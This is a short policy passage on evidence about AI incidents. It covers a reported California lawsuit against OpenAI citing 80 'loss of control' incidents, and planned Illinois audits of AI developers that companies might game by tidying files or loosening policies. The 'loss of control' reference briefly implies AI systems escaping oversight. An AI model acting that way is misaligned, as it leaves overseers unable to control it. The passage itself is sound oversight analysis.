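Lawsuits can reveal incidents that a company would not report, but lawyers choose the incidents that help them win. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control."

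Illinois is due to require audits of AI developers from 2028. Regular audits could give researchers comparable records from several companies, including those that had no accident. Voluntary arrangements may never provide such records. But a company could tidy its files or put off a risky test before a scheduled audit. If the auditors check companies against their own safety policies, a company could also loosen its policy beforehand to pass more easily. Researchers who had been classifying policy revisions since before 2028 could see whether companies did this.
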